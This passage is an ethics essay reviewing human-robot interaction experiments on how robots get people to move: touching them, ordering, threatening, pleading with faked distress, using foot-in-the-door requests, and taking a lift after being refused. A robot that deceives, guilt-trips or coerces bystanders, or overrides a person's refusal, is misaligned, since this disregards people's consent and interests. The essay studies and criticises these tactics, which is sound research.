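Shrestha, Kobayashi and colleagues (2015), in *An investigation into the social acceptance of using contact*, had a robot touch 44 people who were blocking its way and didn't know it was coming. Only some had experience with robots, and only some got a spoken warning from the robot. People who got the warning responded much more favourably, but experience made little difference. In general the participants did not find the contact uncomfortable and did not oppose it "if deemed necessary".

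That last condition matters a lot. Touching someone is necessary only if the robot has to get past at that moment and at that spot, and the researchers had arranged the situation so that it had to.

The 2019 tests took place in a corridor 2.4 metres wide. Eleven male students aged 20 or 21 took part, all studying mechanical engineering at Waseda and familiar with robotics. In the touch scene, each student stood with his back to the robot, talking to an experimenter, while a recording of city noise drowned out the robot's voice. The robot with the arm got through every time, while a comparison robot that could only stop and wait never did, because no student noticed it. The students also rated their feelings slightly better after being touched than after encountering the waiting robot.

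The first result, that touch reaches people who can't see or hear a robot, is unsurprising. The ratings are weaker evidence than they seem. A student who never noticed the waiting robot was rating an encounter he didn't know had happened. The team also attributes the good ratings to students feeling apologetic for having been in the way, although they had done nothing wrong by standing in a corridor. If people approve of the touch because it makes them feel they owe the robot space, their approval is partly a product of the method and comes close to the misplaced guilt described by the trickery account of manipulation.

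Sugano reports that people found the robot's passing somewhat more unnatural and unpleasant with touch than without it, though not noticeably more frightening.

Ten people, nine of them men, tested the 2023 loop. In one part, the team told them to stand still because they were holding delicate luggage. A robot without the final check kept touching them, while one with the check touched them, detected that nothing had changed and backed away. The published account is inconsistent about which robot they preferred, because it reports worse questionnaire scores for the one that backed away but concludes that backing away made the encounter more acceptable. The study therefore can't settle the question, though it would be surprising if people preferred the robot that wouldn't stop.

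In another part of the study, the ten participants were free to respond as they liked, and all of them made way. Six moved when the robot spoke, and the other four moved when it touched them. Some of those four said the touch had helped. One hadn't known whom the robot was talking to, and another hadn't known how far to move until the arm showed them. Their comments suggest that touch can inform people as well as pressure them, for example by making clear which person in a group the robot is addressing.

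None of these samples can show how the public would react. The 21 participants in the two later experiments were all young, and only one was a woman. Unlike a healthy engineering student, many people have reasons to mind a hand on the back, such as poor balance, a painful shoulder or a past assault. The 2023 team acknowledges that all its participants were Japanese and that people from other cultures might be less comfortable. Everyone, including the 44 who didn't see the robot coming, had agreed to take part in an experiment.

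### Consent or a warning

It is sometimes acceptable for a robot to touch someone without their prior consent. If a stranger drops a glove on a noisy platform, you tap them on the shoulder, and you can't ask first because the tap is how you get their attention. For the same reason, a robot could tap someone who was about to step backwards off a ledge.

But those taps benefit the person who gets them, while the Waseda robot touches people so that it can get by. People also tap strangers for that reason, and most of us put up with it, so there is probably some implied consent to it. That consent covers a touch that alerts someone to the robot much more clearly than one that keeps pressing in a chosen direction until a gap opens.

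A spoken warning gives people a chance to move or object only if they hear it, so the finding about warnings doesn't settle whether the robot may touch people as long as it speaks first. Most people who hear the warning will simply move, as six of the ten did in 2023, so the touch is most useful for people who can't hear it, such as the students in the noisy corridor. For them, the touch is as unexpected as if the robot had said nothing, and this would happen to a deaf person every time.

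In a separate experiment, a robotic nurse wiped the forearms of 56 people lying in a hospital bed, and those it warned aloud tended to respond less favourably. The researchers suspected that the voice startled them and that seeing the arm reach out was warning enough. People may only need to know that the touch is coming, however they find out. They also liked the same wipe better when they thought the nurse was cleaning them than when they thought it was comforting them. People evidently care what a touch is for, and it would be worth testing whether they feel differently about one that serves only the robot, which the Waseda studies didn't do.

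A better design would separate getting someone's attention from getting them to move. The robot would tap once, lightly, pull back its arm, and wait for the person to turn round. Then it could ask them to move, with a gesture or a screen if the place is noisy, and accept the answer. The person still wouldn't have consented to the tap, but they could decide about everything after it. This design would also need much less force. Sugano describes a robot that stops pressing above 25 newtons because the person might fall, while the 2023 loop allows 50 newtons.

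### Whether to go round first

A robot that starts with the weakest inducement uses the stronger ones less often and gives people time to notice what is happening. In the free trials of 2023, the robot touched four people, but it would have touched ten if it had gone straight to touch.

Oddly, though, the detour comes last. The team ranks its inducements by how much they intrude on the person, and by that ranking going round should come first, since the person doesn't have to do anything. It comes last because the list contains only ways of getting someone to move, and the robot turns to its own route when the list runs out. The comparison with furniture still shows here, because the person in the corridor is treated only as an obstacle, and the only drawback of going round them is the time it takes the robot.

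The team's order is defensible in part. Detours take time and sometimes send the robot through another group of people, who then have to deal with it. Squeezing silently behind somebody can be worse than speaking, because they may step back into the robot. It would also be unreasonable for a robot to go round a whole building to avoid saying "excuse me". These are reasons to speak before taking a detour, but they do very little to justify touching someone first when the robot has already asked, got no response, and has another corridor open. In the 2023 trials, trying a detour before touch would have spared the four people the touch, though it would have taken the robot some extra time.

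*Reactive, Proactive, and Inducible Proximal Crowd Robot Navigation Method* (2022), by the same team, describes another approach. Its planner generates paths that avoid people, pass close to them or involve touching them, then picks the best one based on the forces on people and the robot's efficiency. The robot can therefore choose a detour at the outset, rather than only after touching someone has failed. The choice depends on how heavily the planner weighs force on a person against the robot's time, much as the merging car's behavior depends on the weight it gives to the other driver's delay. If the weight on force is small, the robot will touch people to save even a little time.

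The Waseda group has also had a robot learn, in simulation, when to use its voice. If engineers extended this to touch and rewarded only speed, the robot might learn to skip the polite steps, and people would lose the protection of having those steps come first.

### People touch each other in crowds

The engineers reply that people also touch each other to get through crowds. Passengers leaving a full train often put a hand on a stranger's back or lean on a shoulder, and this isn't usually considered assault. *Autonomous Mobile Robot Moving Through Static Crowd* (2020), by Imaoka, Kitazawa and colleagues at Panasonic and Waseda, describes a cheaper arm with a single joint and presents the method as compatible with the "physical contact signaling used by humans". *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* (2020), which describes another group's work with the humanoid robot Pepper,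 also treats touch as sometimes necessary in crowded, noisy places, and limits it to parts of the body that are socially acceptable to touch.

Morgenstein, Jiao and Sentis (2023) add in *Learning Contact-based Navigation in Crowds* that a robot that stops suddenly in a moving crowd may trip people, which could hurt them more than a gentle bump would. In a packed subway there may be no path that avoids contact, so a robot that must never touch anyone can't work there.

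This is a good argument in packed places such as a full platform, where everybody is touching everybody, the robot has no way round, and stopping is also a hazard. But Morgenstein and colleagues point out that the Waseda touching study was not designed for crowds in which a robot can find no free path. It dealt with people who were standing still, the setting in which Waseda has tested the arm most. The argument is weakest there, because stopping is safe and there may be another route.

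The case for letting a robot touch people is strongest in dense crowds, but robots perform worse there. Morgenstein and colleagues trained a robot without an arm to move through simulated crowds while keeping any contact below 130 newtons, the average pain threshold for the lower leg. At densities above one person per square metre, the robot exceeded that limit in 27% of trials. They blame the camera's blind spots and motors that couldn't stop the robot in time, both of which better hardware could improve.

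The robot's touch differs from human touch in other ways as well. A passenger who pushes past you is usually as stuck as you are, and would put up with the same from you. They can feel you flinch, see that you're holding a baby and say sorry. Sugano's version of the Waseda arm partly makes up for this by stopping when the person starts to move or the force gets too high, but a force sensor can't detect that someone is frightened. People also choose whom to touch. They'll often wait behind a frail old man or a stranger who looks upset, and put a hand on the shoulder of someone who looks as if they won't mind, whereas the robot decides from the width of a gap and the angle of a person's head.

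In one pair of experiments, however, people were more lenient about a robot that broke the norms of personal space than about a person who did. Perhaps a machine's hand seems less insulting or less sexual than a stranger's. If this leniency extends to touch, a robot may be able to do a little more than a human stranger without giving offence. But that wouldn't make the touch any safer for someone with poor balance, and people who have never met such a robot can hardly have agreed to be lenient with it.

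## A cleaning robot that asks, orders, threatens or pleads

A robot without an arm can still get people to move by talking to them. It can give a reason or an order, threaten them or beg. The traveller at the station lockers comes from an online study in which Babel and colleagues compared fifteen strategies for clearing the way, most of them spoken. A similar study set in a kitchen followed. Participants reported whether they would move and whether they approved of the robot's behaviour, and the two answers often didn't match.

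### Fifteen ways to clear a hallway

The station study had 61 participants, nearly all of them students. They watched short videos of an industrial cleaning machine, a small Roomba vacuum cleaner and the child-sized humanoid robot Pepper, each driving towards the camera. The last video showed a person pushing the industrial machine. Participants then imagined themselves as the traveller and read what the robot or human cleaner did or said.

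Six of the strategies were friendly: a polite request, thanks, an apology, a joke, a plea for pity and a promise of public praise. Six were harsh: giving an order, saying "Get out of the way!" three times, threatening to call security, approaching jerkily, touching the luggage, and getting louder until bystanders noticed. The researchers classed three others as neutral: waiting in silence, explaining the task and pointing out its benefits.

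For each strategy, participants said whether they would move immediately, move, move once they had finished with the luggage, or stay put. Finishing with the luggage first did not count as complying. Participants also rated how acceptable, polite, trustworthy and frightening the behaviour was. Each person saw only five strategies, so about twenty people rated each one, and the compliance rate for any one strategy could easily be off by twenty percentage points.

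The kitchen study had 93 participants aged 18 to 75. They imagined preparing for a party that would start in 15 minutes while a robot needed to vacuum the same floor. The threat was now "If you do not leave the kitchen, I will go on strike", and even the robot that only waited began by saying that it would like to continue. For comparison, participants also imagined a member of their household and a domestic help in the robot's place.

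### Harsh strategies gained nothing

People disliked the harsh strategies and said they would give in to them less often than to the polite ones. Babel and colleagues had expected the dislike, but they had also expected the harsh strategies to get more compliance. In the station, the type of strategy made a small difference to compliance (F(2, 114) = 4.7, p < 0.05, partial η² = 0.08) and a much larger one to approval (F(2, 120) = 128.3, p < 0.001, partial η² = 0.68). Partial η² is roughly the share of the remaining variation that the type of strategy accounts for.

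In the kitchen, harsh strategies reduced compliance more (partial η² = 0.23) than in the station, and about a third of the people the robot ordered or threatened refused outright. Nine people wrote that they would switch the robot off if it used a harsh strategy. Few strangers in a station would think of that, although one participant there mentioned the emergency button.

In both studies, participants found no strategy more acceptable than waiting. Polite requests and explanations were about as acceptable and got more people to move, so these figures give a designer little reason to try anything harsher.

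The two strategies that used an audience had very different results. When the robot promised to thank the traveller so that people nearby would notice, 86% said they would comply. When it got louder to draw attention to the traveller, only 41% said they would, and 11% said they would not move at all. An apology or a thank-you worked as well as the promise of public thanks, so the audience may not have helped.

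In the station study, approval of a strategy did not correlate with compliance. A strong link would probably have shown up among 61 people, so any link there is likely to be weak. In the kitchen, approval and compliance correlated at 0.39 to 0.46.

Compliance in the station was linked instead to a sense that the robot was in charge. For the harsh strategies, each extra point on a five-point scale of the robot's power was associated with four times the odds of a more compliant answer. This may be partly circular, because one of the questions about power was who had asserted themselves, and someone who steps aside will naturally name the robot. But circularity can't explain the result in the kitchen, where people who thought the robot was more powerful complied less. Babel and colleagues suggest that people in public may give way to a robot they disapprove of because they feel watched and in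 a weaker position, while at home they feel entitled to overrule it.

All of these answers are people's predictions of their own behavior. Defying a robot on a screen has no consequences, and somebody who ticks "I do not go out of the agent's way" might still move when a heavy machine approaches, while somebody who promises to move immediately might finish zipping the bag first.

### From the screen towards real encounters

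In a follow-up by the same group, 57 people wearing virtual-reality headsets sorted dishes against the clock in a simulated kitchen. A humanoid robot came in, said it would like to clean there and, except in a control group, made a request. If the person hadn't stepped aside within ten seconds, it made a different one. The researchers combined a polite request, an order and an appeal to the benefits of a clean kitchen in six sequences.

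This time the researchers could see whether people moved. Roughly 40 to 60% did, and no sequence did significantly better than another. The groups had only about eight people each, so the study could have detected only a very large difference. People approved less of the sequences that began with an order, but only in the first of two rounds. One woman, who got a polite request followed by an order, counts as having complied, but she explained that she moved because the robot was so determined that it would otherwise have kept bothering her.

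*It Will Not Take Long!* (2022) reports an online study in which 103 participants had six encounters with the same household robot over two sessions. The robot asked politely, gave an order or played down its request, and it either thanked people for complying or didn't. Playing down the request and then thanking people worked best, and it was the only strategy for which people said they would comply about as readily with the robot as with a member of their household. People also came to trust the robot more over the encounters.

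Playing down a request is fine if the job really is short. If a home robot says an hour's vacuuming will be quick, the people who live there will soon stop believing it. A robot in a station could keep telling the same lie, because every few minutes it could tell it to a stranger who hadn't heard it before.

The largest follow-up, *A Robot Jumping the Queue* (Babel, Welsch and colleagues, 2024), showed 335 people videos in which they had called a small lift and were waiting with heavy shopping. A humanoid delivery robot arrived, and the lift could carry only one of them. The robot said either "Would you please let me go first?" or "Let me go first!" and added that the food would get cold. If the robot took the lift, participants had to wait at the screen for 30 seconds before continuing.

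Beforehand, participants read a short text about how the robot would behave. One version described it as submissive and said it would give priority to humans. The other described it as dominant and said it would not always do so. In some groups the robot then waited for the next ride, while in others it went in first, even if a participant had chosen to take the lift.

People approved more of the polite request than of the order, but they were not significantly more willing to let the robot go first. Their willingness also depended on what they had read about the robot. Among people who got the polite request and had watched the robot take the lift in an earlier round, 83% of those who had read that it was dominant would let it go first, compared with 62% of those who had read that it was submissive. The description of the robot as dominant may have persuaded some people that it was entitled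 to priority. It also gave them reason to think that resisting was pointless.

A robot that takes the lift after someone says no hasn't really made a request. "Would you please" suggests that the answer will affect what happens, but here the answer made no difference. By O'Neill's test, the polite robot that went in anyway did no better than the one that gave orders.

Experiments with physical robots are fewer and smaller. Babel and colleagues describe one in which a small robot negotiated the right of way at a door without speaking, and people respected its right of way in only half of the encounters. Some participants said they would have liked it to ask. In *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025), Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid seated 20 people behind a line of red tape and told them that no robot should cross it. A researcher then steered a Pepper robot that needed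 to come closer to see what each person had drawn. The robot sometimes asked before crossing the line and sometimes crossed without asking.

Participants trusted the robot more when it asked (F(1, 19) = 23.84, p < 0.001). Explaining why it needed to come closer made no significant difference. The timing may be partly responsible, because when the robot crossed without asking, it explained itself only afterwards, when the person had nothing left to decide. One participant said an explanation should come before the crossing or not at all. The robot was also breaking a rule the researchers had just announced, which probably accounts for some of the lost trust. The study measured trust, so it can't show whether people would get out of a robot's way.

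### Sorting the wordings

Babel and colleagues sorted their strategies by how pleasant they expected people to find them. A moral sorting depends on how each one works.

| What the cleaning robot says | How it gets the traveller to move | Kind of influence |
|---|---|---|
| "Please clear the way, as I have to clean here" | Gives a reason | Persuasion, if the reason is true |
| "Step aside!" | Sounds as if it has authority | Pressure |
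| "Get out of the way!" three times | Creates a nuisance that ends when the traveller moves | Pressure |
| "Please clear the way for me, otherwise I have to call the security service!" | Attaches a penalty to refusing | Coercion |
| "I'm just a poor cleaner who has to do its job" | Evokes pity for a hardship that doesn't exist | Manipulation |
| Promises good weather tomorrow | Makes the traveller smile | Harmless, since nobody believes it |

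Giving a reason is an honest way to persuade someone only if the reason is true, and "I have to clean here" may not be entirely true. The robot has to clean the hallway at some point, but it may not have to clean this part now. Four people in the kitchen study wrote that they would tell the robot to drive round them, and the researchers in the virtual-reality study concluded from feedback that they needed a better justification for not cleaning around the person first. If the far end of the station hallway is empty and just as dirty, the robot has a weak reason for interrupting the traveller, even if it asks politely.

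The threat to call security is coercion because it would make travellers worse off for using the lockers as intended, which they are entitled to do. A guard who makes the same threat to somebody blocking a fire exit is enforcing a rule, but the traveller at the lockers has broken no rule that security could enforce. If the robot cannot call anyone, the threat is also a lie.

In the kitchen study, one robot pointed out that if it couldn't vacuum now, the kitchen wouldn't be clean for the party. This is a warning rather than a threat because the dirty floor would result from the delay itself, and it gives the host a consequence to consider. Another robot threatened to withhold a service from its owner by going on strike. Participants rated this one of the two most frightening strategies in the kitchen, though many people would presumably take it as a joke.

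An order doesn't include a penalty, so its wording alone isn't coercive. But a traveller who has never encountered such a robot may wonder what happens to people who ignore it, and the less they know, the closer the order comes to a threat.

Public praise is harder to judge. Once the robot has announced that people nearby will notice, a traveller who keeps loading the locker has to refuse in front of them, even though missing the praise itself does no harm. In the lift study, Babel and colleagues suggest that a person should perhaps always be able to decline without fearing consequences such as shame. Shaming people until they move clearly fails that standard, and promising praise in advance may also fail it for people who are easily embarrassed. The robot could avoid this by thanking people after they move.

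The kitchen study also included the foot-in-the-door technique, in which the robot first asks the host to step aside and, once they agree, asks them to leave the kitchen. People who have agreed to a small request tend to feel committed, which makes them more likely to agree to a larger one. Nothing is wrong with asking twice if the robot only discovers after the first step that it needs more room. But if it planned both requests from the start, it is using the small one to weaken the person's resistance, and most people won't realise this. The command "Leave the kitchen!" is ruder but has no hidden purpose. Participants nevertheless rated the foot-in-the-door technique about as acceptable as the neutral strategies, and Babel and colleagues recommend it for use in homes.

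### Pity for a machine

A human cleaner who says "I'm just a poor cleaner who has to do its job" may be making a fair appeal. If the floor isn't finished by the end of the shift, the cleaner might have to stay late or face an angry supervisor, and a considerate traveller would want to know that. Staying late doesn't matter to the robot, and an angry supervisor can't make it unhappy. Participants in the station study seem to have felt this difference, because they accepted the plea more readily from the human cleaner than from any of the robots.

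On the trickery account of manipulation, the robot is meant to make travellers feel guilt that nothing justifies. This can work even if they know it is a machine, because people can be moved by a display of feeling without believing the feeling is real, as they are by films. A designer could exploit that response without deceiving anyone.

The plea did poorly when presented as a line of text. People trusted it less than most of the other friendly strategies and found it more frightening. The paper's summary describes it as neither accepted nor effective, although the detailed results list every strategy except the order as more effective than waiting. A robot in the room can also use its voice and body to plead.

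Briggs and Scheutz, in *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior*, tested a much stronger appeal with Nao, a small humanoid robot. Each participant first saw the robot place the last can on a red tower, raise its arms and say how proud it was of its work. The participant then gave it spoken orders to knock down towers, including the red one. Participants were told that at least one tower had to fall and that more would be better.

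In one version the robot obeyed every order, and in another it protested when the participant told it to knock down the red tower. After the first order it said that it had just built the tower, and after the second that it had worked really hard on it. After the third it said "Please, no!", knelt, put its head in its hand and made sobbing noises. If the participant insisted again, the robot walked slowly to the tower with its head down.

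All ten people whose robot obeyed knocked down the red tower, compared with six of the ten whose robot protested. With so few people, the difference is only just significant on the one-sided test that Briggs and Scheutz used (p = 0.043), and a two-sided test would give about 0.087. Two further groups make the result more convincing. Of 13 more people who met the protesting robot, five or six knocked down the tower (the paper gives both figures). In another group, seven of 14 did so when a second robot protested on behalf of the one that had built the tower. Across the three groups that faced a protest, about half of the 37 participants gave up on the order to knock it down.

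The protest also made people uncomfortable. In the first experiment, people rated their comfort with ordering the robot to knock down the red tower on a nine-point scale, averaging 5.0 with the protest and 8.5 without it. Among those who faced it, people who spared the tower reported no more discomfort than those who knocked it down, so the protest seems to have upset many people without changing what they did. A pleading robot in a busy station could likewise upset people who have a good reason to stay where they are.

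It isn't clear how far people had to believe in the robot's distress. In the group of 13, those who thought somebody was operating the robot remotely were more likely to insist, but this was not the case in the group of 14. Some participants tried to bargain, and one offered to help rebuild the tower. Afterwards, another said they would spare the tower next time because knocking it down had "made the robot cry".

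These results probably overstate what a sobbing cleaning robot could achieve. The participants had watched the robot build the tower, and they could easily spare it by choosing another. The traveller at the locker would have to interrupt a task and might miss a train.

Briggs and Scheutz wanted to know whether such displays could stop people from giving robots unethical orders. They warn that the displays can also distress people and encourage one-sided attachments to machines, and they ask designers to consider whether the harm avoided outweighs the harm caused. A robot that sobs to stop its operator from injuring someone might pass that test, but one that sobs so it can finish cleaning a floor would not, because the worst it could prevent is a delay.

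The cleaning robot could still appeal to sympathy honestly if a person really would suffer from the delay. It could tell the traveller, "If I can't finish here, a colleague will have to clean this by hand tonight." If this is true, the traveller has a reason to care, because the colleague is human and would feel the burden.

### Whether a robot can claim to go first

A robot's claim to go first, if it has one, must also come from a person. In *The Human Behind the Robot*, Babel, Hock and colleagues (2024) argue that many robots act as proxies for people and that the public tends to forget this. For example, someone who pushes in front of a robot in a food queue delays the person who sent it to fetch lunch.

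Eighty-six people from many countries imagined eleven conflicts with robots and self-driving cars, and estimated how likely they were to give the machine priority in each. The average ranged from 29% for an empty car looking for a parking space to 83% for a robot already waiting in a food queue. The average was 20 percentage points higher for the car when it was full of passengers, and 14 points higher for a telepresence robot, which lets someone take part from a distance through a screen, when a human user was connected.

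The researchers regard the lower priority for the empty car as a bias, because it might be on its way to collect just as many people. That conclusion seems hasty. Passengers lose time while their car looks for a space, but an empty car can often keep driving without making anybody wait. The participants didn't know whether anyone was waiting for the empty car, and giving more weight to people they could see isn't obviously biased.

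Many participants explained the food queue result in terms of ordinary fairness. One wrote that the robot "is picking up food for someone and got there first". Participants could reach this conclusion by applying the rule of first come, first served to the person who had sent the robot, without thinking of the robot as their equal.

In the station hallway, the same rule favours the traveller, who was already loading the locker when the robot arrived. It also favours the neighbour with the heavy shopping, who had already called the lift. A robot sent on someone's behalf can't have a stronger claim than that person. If a hungry customer came down and asked to take the lift first, the neighbour could politely refuse, and can refuse the customer's robot too.

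Urgency can change who should go first. A robot carrying medicine that a patient needs within minutes should have priority, just as a nurse carrying it should, and Babel and colleagues suggest that medical delivery robots might get the same right of way as emergency vehicles. A cleaning robot's work usually isn't that urgent. It acts for the station's operator and, indirectly, for everyone who prefers a clean floor, including the traveller at the locker. Each of them has a small interest in the cleaning, and for most of them a ten-minute delay on this stretch of floor would make little difference. There is more reason to let the robot go first if the traveller is going to spend an hour repacking, since waiting could then hold up the whole cleaning round.

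Even in a queue, a robot isn't quite the same as its owner. Waiting takes people's time, which discourages them from joining too many queues. An owner who sends a robot spends almost no time, and an owner with ten robots can hold ten places. Babel and colleagues raise this problem and leave it open. Even with a human operator connected, one participant wrote of feeling "a little cheated as they aren't waiting there in person". A rule of one place per person served would stop an owner from using ten robots to hold ten places, but the owner could still stay at home while others wait in person.

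Babel and colleagues also consider the more radical idea of treating any robot as a person's proxy when nobody can tell whether it is one. This would protect a disabled owner who relies on a robot to do the shopping. But it would also give every company's robot the same priority as a person, and strangers would be worse off for not knowing whom it serves. The operator usually knows, and could have the robot display this information. A label such as "urgent medicine" would let people judge for themselves whether the robot should have priority, though somebody would have to check that operators used the label truthfully.

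### What approval ratings can show

Surveys like these give designers good grounds for ruling out the harsh strategies. If people in a survey found a threat rude and frightening, a designer can't reasonably believe that travellers would accept one. Ratings of fear and distrust are also direct evidence of harm.

A high rating is weaker evidence that a strategy is permissible, because people can object only to what they notice. Participants who read "Step aside!" could see everything that was wrong with it, while those who got the foot-in-the-door requests could easily miss that the first was preparing them for the second. Ratings will therefore tend to be too high for methods that work by going unnoticed. Explaining the method before asking for a rating would help, as would asking again afterwards whether people minded.

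Compliance is an even poorer guide. Suppose that 100 travellers block a robot during the day. Moving would take 70 of them a few seconds, but would make the other 30 miss their trains. A good request would move only the 70. A threat that moved all 100 would have a higher compliance rate but would be worse, because 30 people would miss their trains. Some refusals can also be a sign that people still feel free to refuse. The virtual-reality study similarly describes compliance of 90 to 100% with a household robot as undesirable outside an emergency.

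In the lift study, Babel and colleagues suggest that the public may need a "mindset change" and should come to see service robots more as equals. Reading that a robot was dominant did make people more willing to give way, so a campaign to change attitudes might well work. But a company that gets people to give way by calling its robots dominant hasn't shown that the robots ought to go first. The researchers seem aware of this difficulty, since they also ask whether society should simply accept that robots can't always perform at their best.

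People's disapproval of what a robot does is also limited evidence that the robot is wrong to do it. One participant in the survey of proxies explained a refusal to give way with "The robot can wait. I am a human." That would be a poor reason to hold up a robot carrying urgent medicine. People may also have rated silent waiting so highly because they didn't have to put up with the dirty floor. And a robot would be right to order people away from a gas leak even if everyone found it rude.

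An average can also hide the views that matter most. In the lift study's groups where the robot had promised to wait but went first after asking politely, participants who had been willing to let it go first gave it an average acceptance score of 0.42. Those who had wanted the lift for themselves gave it −1.20 and reported far more anger and resistance. Most participants in these groups had been willing to give way, so the overall average mainly reflects people who hadn't asked to go first. The responses of those who refused are a better starting point for judging whether the robot was entitled to go ahead.

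## Delivery robots that rely on passers-by

Delivery robots on pavements seldom have to tell anyone to move, because people tend to get out of their way. Starship Technologies' robots, which operate in Britain, Estonia and the United States, are knee-high boxes on six wheels and weigh about 35 kilograms. Shop staff load the robot with groceries or coffee, and it drives itself to the customer while Starship employees monitor the fleet remotely. Along the way, it depends on people who have nothing to do with the order to leave it room, tolerate its stops, and sometimes free it from snow or press the button at a crossing.

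A pedestrian who gives way to a delivery robot is an obstacle, since the robot would do at least as well on an empty pavement. A passer-by who rescues one is a tool, since a robot stuck in a snowdrift on an empty street stays there until the company sends someone. On Quinn's view, relying on rescue should be harder to justify than making people give way. But people often enjoy rescuing these robots, and most of those who have been in real danger were only in the robot's way.

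### Making room

Pelikan and colleagues followed robots for three days in Milton Keynes and Northampton, sometimes by ordering a delivery and walking behind the robot. Outside one restaurant, a worker was taking in a delivery beside an open basement door and putting out traffic cones. In about ten seconds, the worker pulled a trolley back as a robot approached, pulled it in twice more as the robot turned one way and then the other, and put down the next cone only after the robot had passed. Elsewhere, a pedestrian caught between a robot and a lamp post turned sideways and lifted a bag out of the way.

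People often accommodate each other, but they usually get something back. Someone who is let through a narrow gap will hurry a little or nod. When the window cleaner made room for the robot, it slowed down instead. Pelikan and colleagues think that accommodation implies some reciprocity, and that designers have yet to work out how a robot could reciprocate.

The robots also get in people's way. One robot braked hard at some markings on the ground, although nothing visible was blocking it, and a pedestrian walking behind it had to throw out an arm for balance. Another robot stopped repeatedly because of wheelie bins on collection day, for 30 seconds to over a minute each time.

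Selected clips can't show how often any of this happens. The Mineta Transportation Institute's *Robots Among Us* (2022) reports a small count from one hour of observation, in which people went round robots far more often than the reverse. When a robot stopped, people stopped too, looked at its front for a second and then edged past or changed direction.

The airport cleaning robots make similar demands on people who are standing still. Brown and colleagues filmed one outside a busy toilet, where travellers were waiting with their luggage for companions. The robot steered between a couple and their bags, and the two had to grab the bags and step back. It then stopped in front of the toilet door. Travellers would recognise that the bags belonged to the couple and know not to pass between them, but the robot treated the gap as open floor.

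Brown and colleagues chose forty clips from six hours of film because something about them stood out, so the clips don't show how common such trouble is. They acknowledge that the delays were short, that the robots mostly avoided collisions, and that the airport considered them a success. Part of that success came from the cleaning staff, who had to supervise the robots and preferred to send them out at night. The researchers worry that small frustrations add up, and will add up faster as the number of robots grows.

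Most people can easily refuse to give way to these robots, because the robots stop for pedestrians and will wait or go round anyone who stands still. That makes them much easier to defend than a vehicle that might not stop. They do worse on openness, because when a robot halts for no visible reason, passers-by can't tell whether it is yielding or stuck.

### Freeing robots from the snow

In December 2021, Anna Dobrosovestnova, a researcher at TU Wien, spent four days watching Starship robots in Tallinn. Heavy snow covered the streets on two of those days. *With a Little Help of Humans* (Dobrosovestnova, Schwaninger and Weiss, 2022) describes the results, and Dobrosovestnova's doctoral thesis, *Inconsequential Encounters* (2025), gives a longer account.

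Dobrosovestnova saw people help a robot five times. Three times the robot was stuck in snow, and passers-by cleared a path with a foot or gave it a gentle push. One person lifted an electric scooter out of a robot's way, and another pressed the button at a crossing. Dobrosovestnova also ordered three deliveries, followed the robots on foot, and collected 194 posts about them from Instagram, Facebook and Twitter. In one post, the writer said that a robot stuck in the snow had asked for help in a synthesised voice, "So I did, and both of us carried on with our day."

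The study shows that passers-by help the robots and how they do it, but not how likely they are to help. A single observer chose places with many robots and did not count the people who walked past a robot in trouble. Some of the posts came from a Facebook page for Starship deliveries, which probably attracts people who like the robots, so the praise in them is weaker evidence than the complaints.

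Even people who wished the robots well disagreed about helping. One wrote that helping is the last thing people should do, because developers need to see where their product fails. Another wanted to help but wondered whether stuck robots were like young animals, which people should leave for the mother to collect.

### A robot that shows what it is unsure about

Yu and colleagues built a robot meant to get help without asking for it out loud. It looked like an ordinary delivery robot and carried a sign reading "on delivery", but two researchers controlled it remotely. They drove it up to a puddle full of leaves on a university campus, where it stopped and flipped open a pair of lenses. Anyone who bent down and looked through them saw a picture of the puddle with the confusing part coloured in, a description of the problem and a request for help. The person could answer by speaking.

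Over 15.5 hours, people helped the robot 29 times, 17 of those times in groups. Most told it that it was safe to go on. A few cleared away leaves, and two pushed it.

The researchers also estimated how many people walked past at each of their three locations. Multiplying those rates by the hours gives about 13,200 passers-by, or about one act of help for every 450 people. The rate was about one in 930 at the busiest location and about one in 200 at the other two. The robot got help roughly once every half hour, counting the time spent returning it to its starting point. A commercial robot that blocked a pavement for that long would be a nuisance.

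Most people never noticed the robot. Of 21 who noticed it but walked on, nine hadn't realised that it needed help, and three were in a hurry. The other nine could tell that it needed help, but five of them left it alone because it was somebody else's property, and three thought the job required someone qualified.

The team added a flagpole that waved and nodded, and later a two-note beep. Neither brought much more help, although people did notice the beep. Yu and colleagues admit that these additions conflicted with their original aim of leaving the initiative to bystanders, and that going further risks manipulation. Companies will also be tempted to make each request harder to ignore than the last, because quiet requests leave people free but mostly fail.

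They also compare their robot with an earlier one that stopped people to ask for directions and got them in only 36 of about 100 encounters. People who looked into the peephole rarely gave up, but they had already chosen to walk over and bend down, while the earlier robot picked people who might have had no interest in it. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which robot would get more help from the same crowd.

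### Whether the company is taking free labour

In some of the posts from Tallinn, people objected to helping at all. One wrote, "Don't give free labor to the company that owns the robots", and others joked that machines were supposed to help people. *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024) distinguishes two ways researchers have understood such help. *Helping-as-work* treats it as invisible labour for a business, while *helping-as-care* emphasises the feelings and relationships involved.

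The usual replies, that the help is voluntary, takes seconds and is often fun, are largely true. Nobody in Tallinn had to push a robot. Of the 24 helpers whom Yu and colleagues interviewed, 13 described the experience as positive and only one clearly disliked it. Nine took satisfaction in being needed, and some said they were relieved that robots weren't about to take over.

A stranger who frees a stuck delivery robot does a little of the work that a driver used to do, because the operator has removed the driver. People have always pushed delivery vans out of the snow, and nobody calls that exploitation, even though the van also belongs to a company. But the van has a driver, who is stuck and cold and will probably help push.

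Suppose that 20 robots in a fleet get stuck each day, and that a passer-by frees each one in 15 seconds. The public gives up five minutes a day in total. If the company had to send a worker out for half an hour each time, it would pay for ten hours of work. Defenders of the practice can point out that the help does a lot of good and takes almost no time, while critics can point out that nearly all of the benefit goes to the company and its customers.

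I think the size of the gain matters less than what the company does when nobody helps. If it promptly sends a worker, then a passer-by who pushes the robot free is doing a favour that saves the worker a trip. But if the company has cut its staff because strangers will probably help, its service depends on those favours, and the pavement stays blocked whenever nobody helps. O'Neill's test can therefore apply to a whole fleet, because people are free to refuse only if the company has planned for them to do so.

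A company could also pay the public back. Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026) reports that cities are exploring ways to get data and revenue from robot companies and use them to make pavements more accessible. This would improve the streets the robots rely on, but the person who pushed the robot wouldn't get any of the money.

### Cuteness and helplessness

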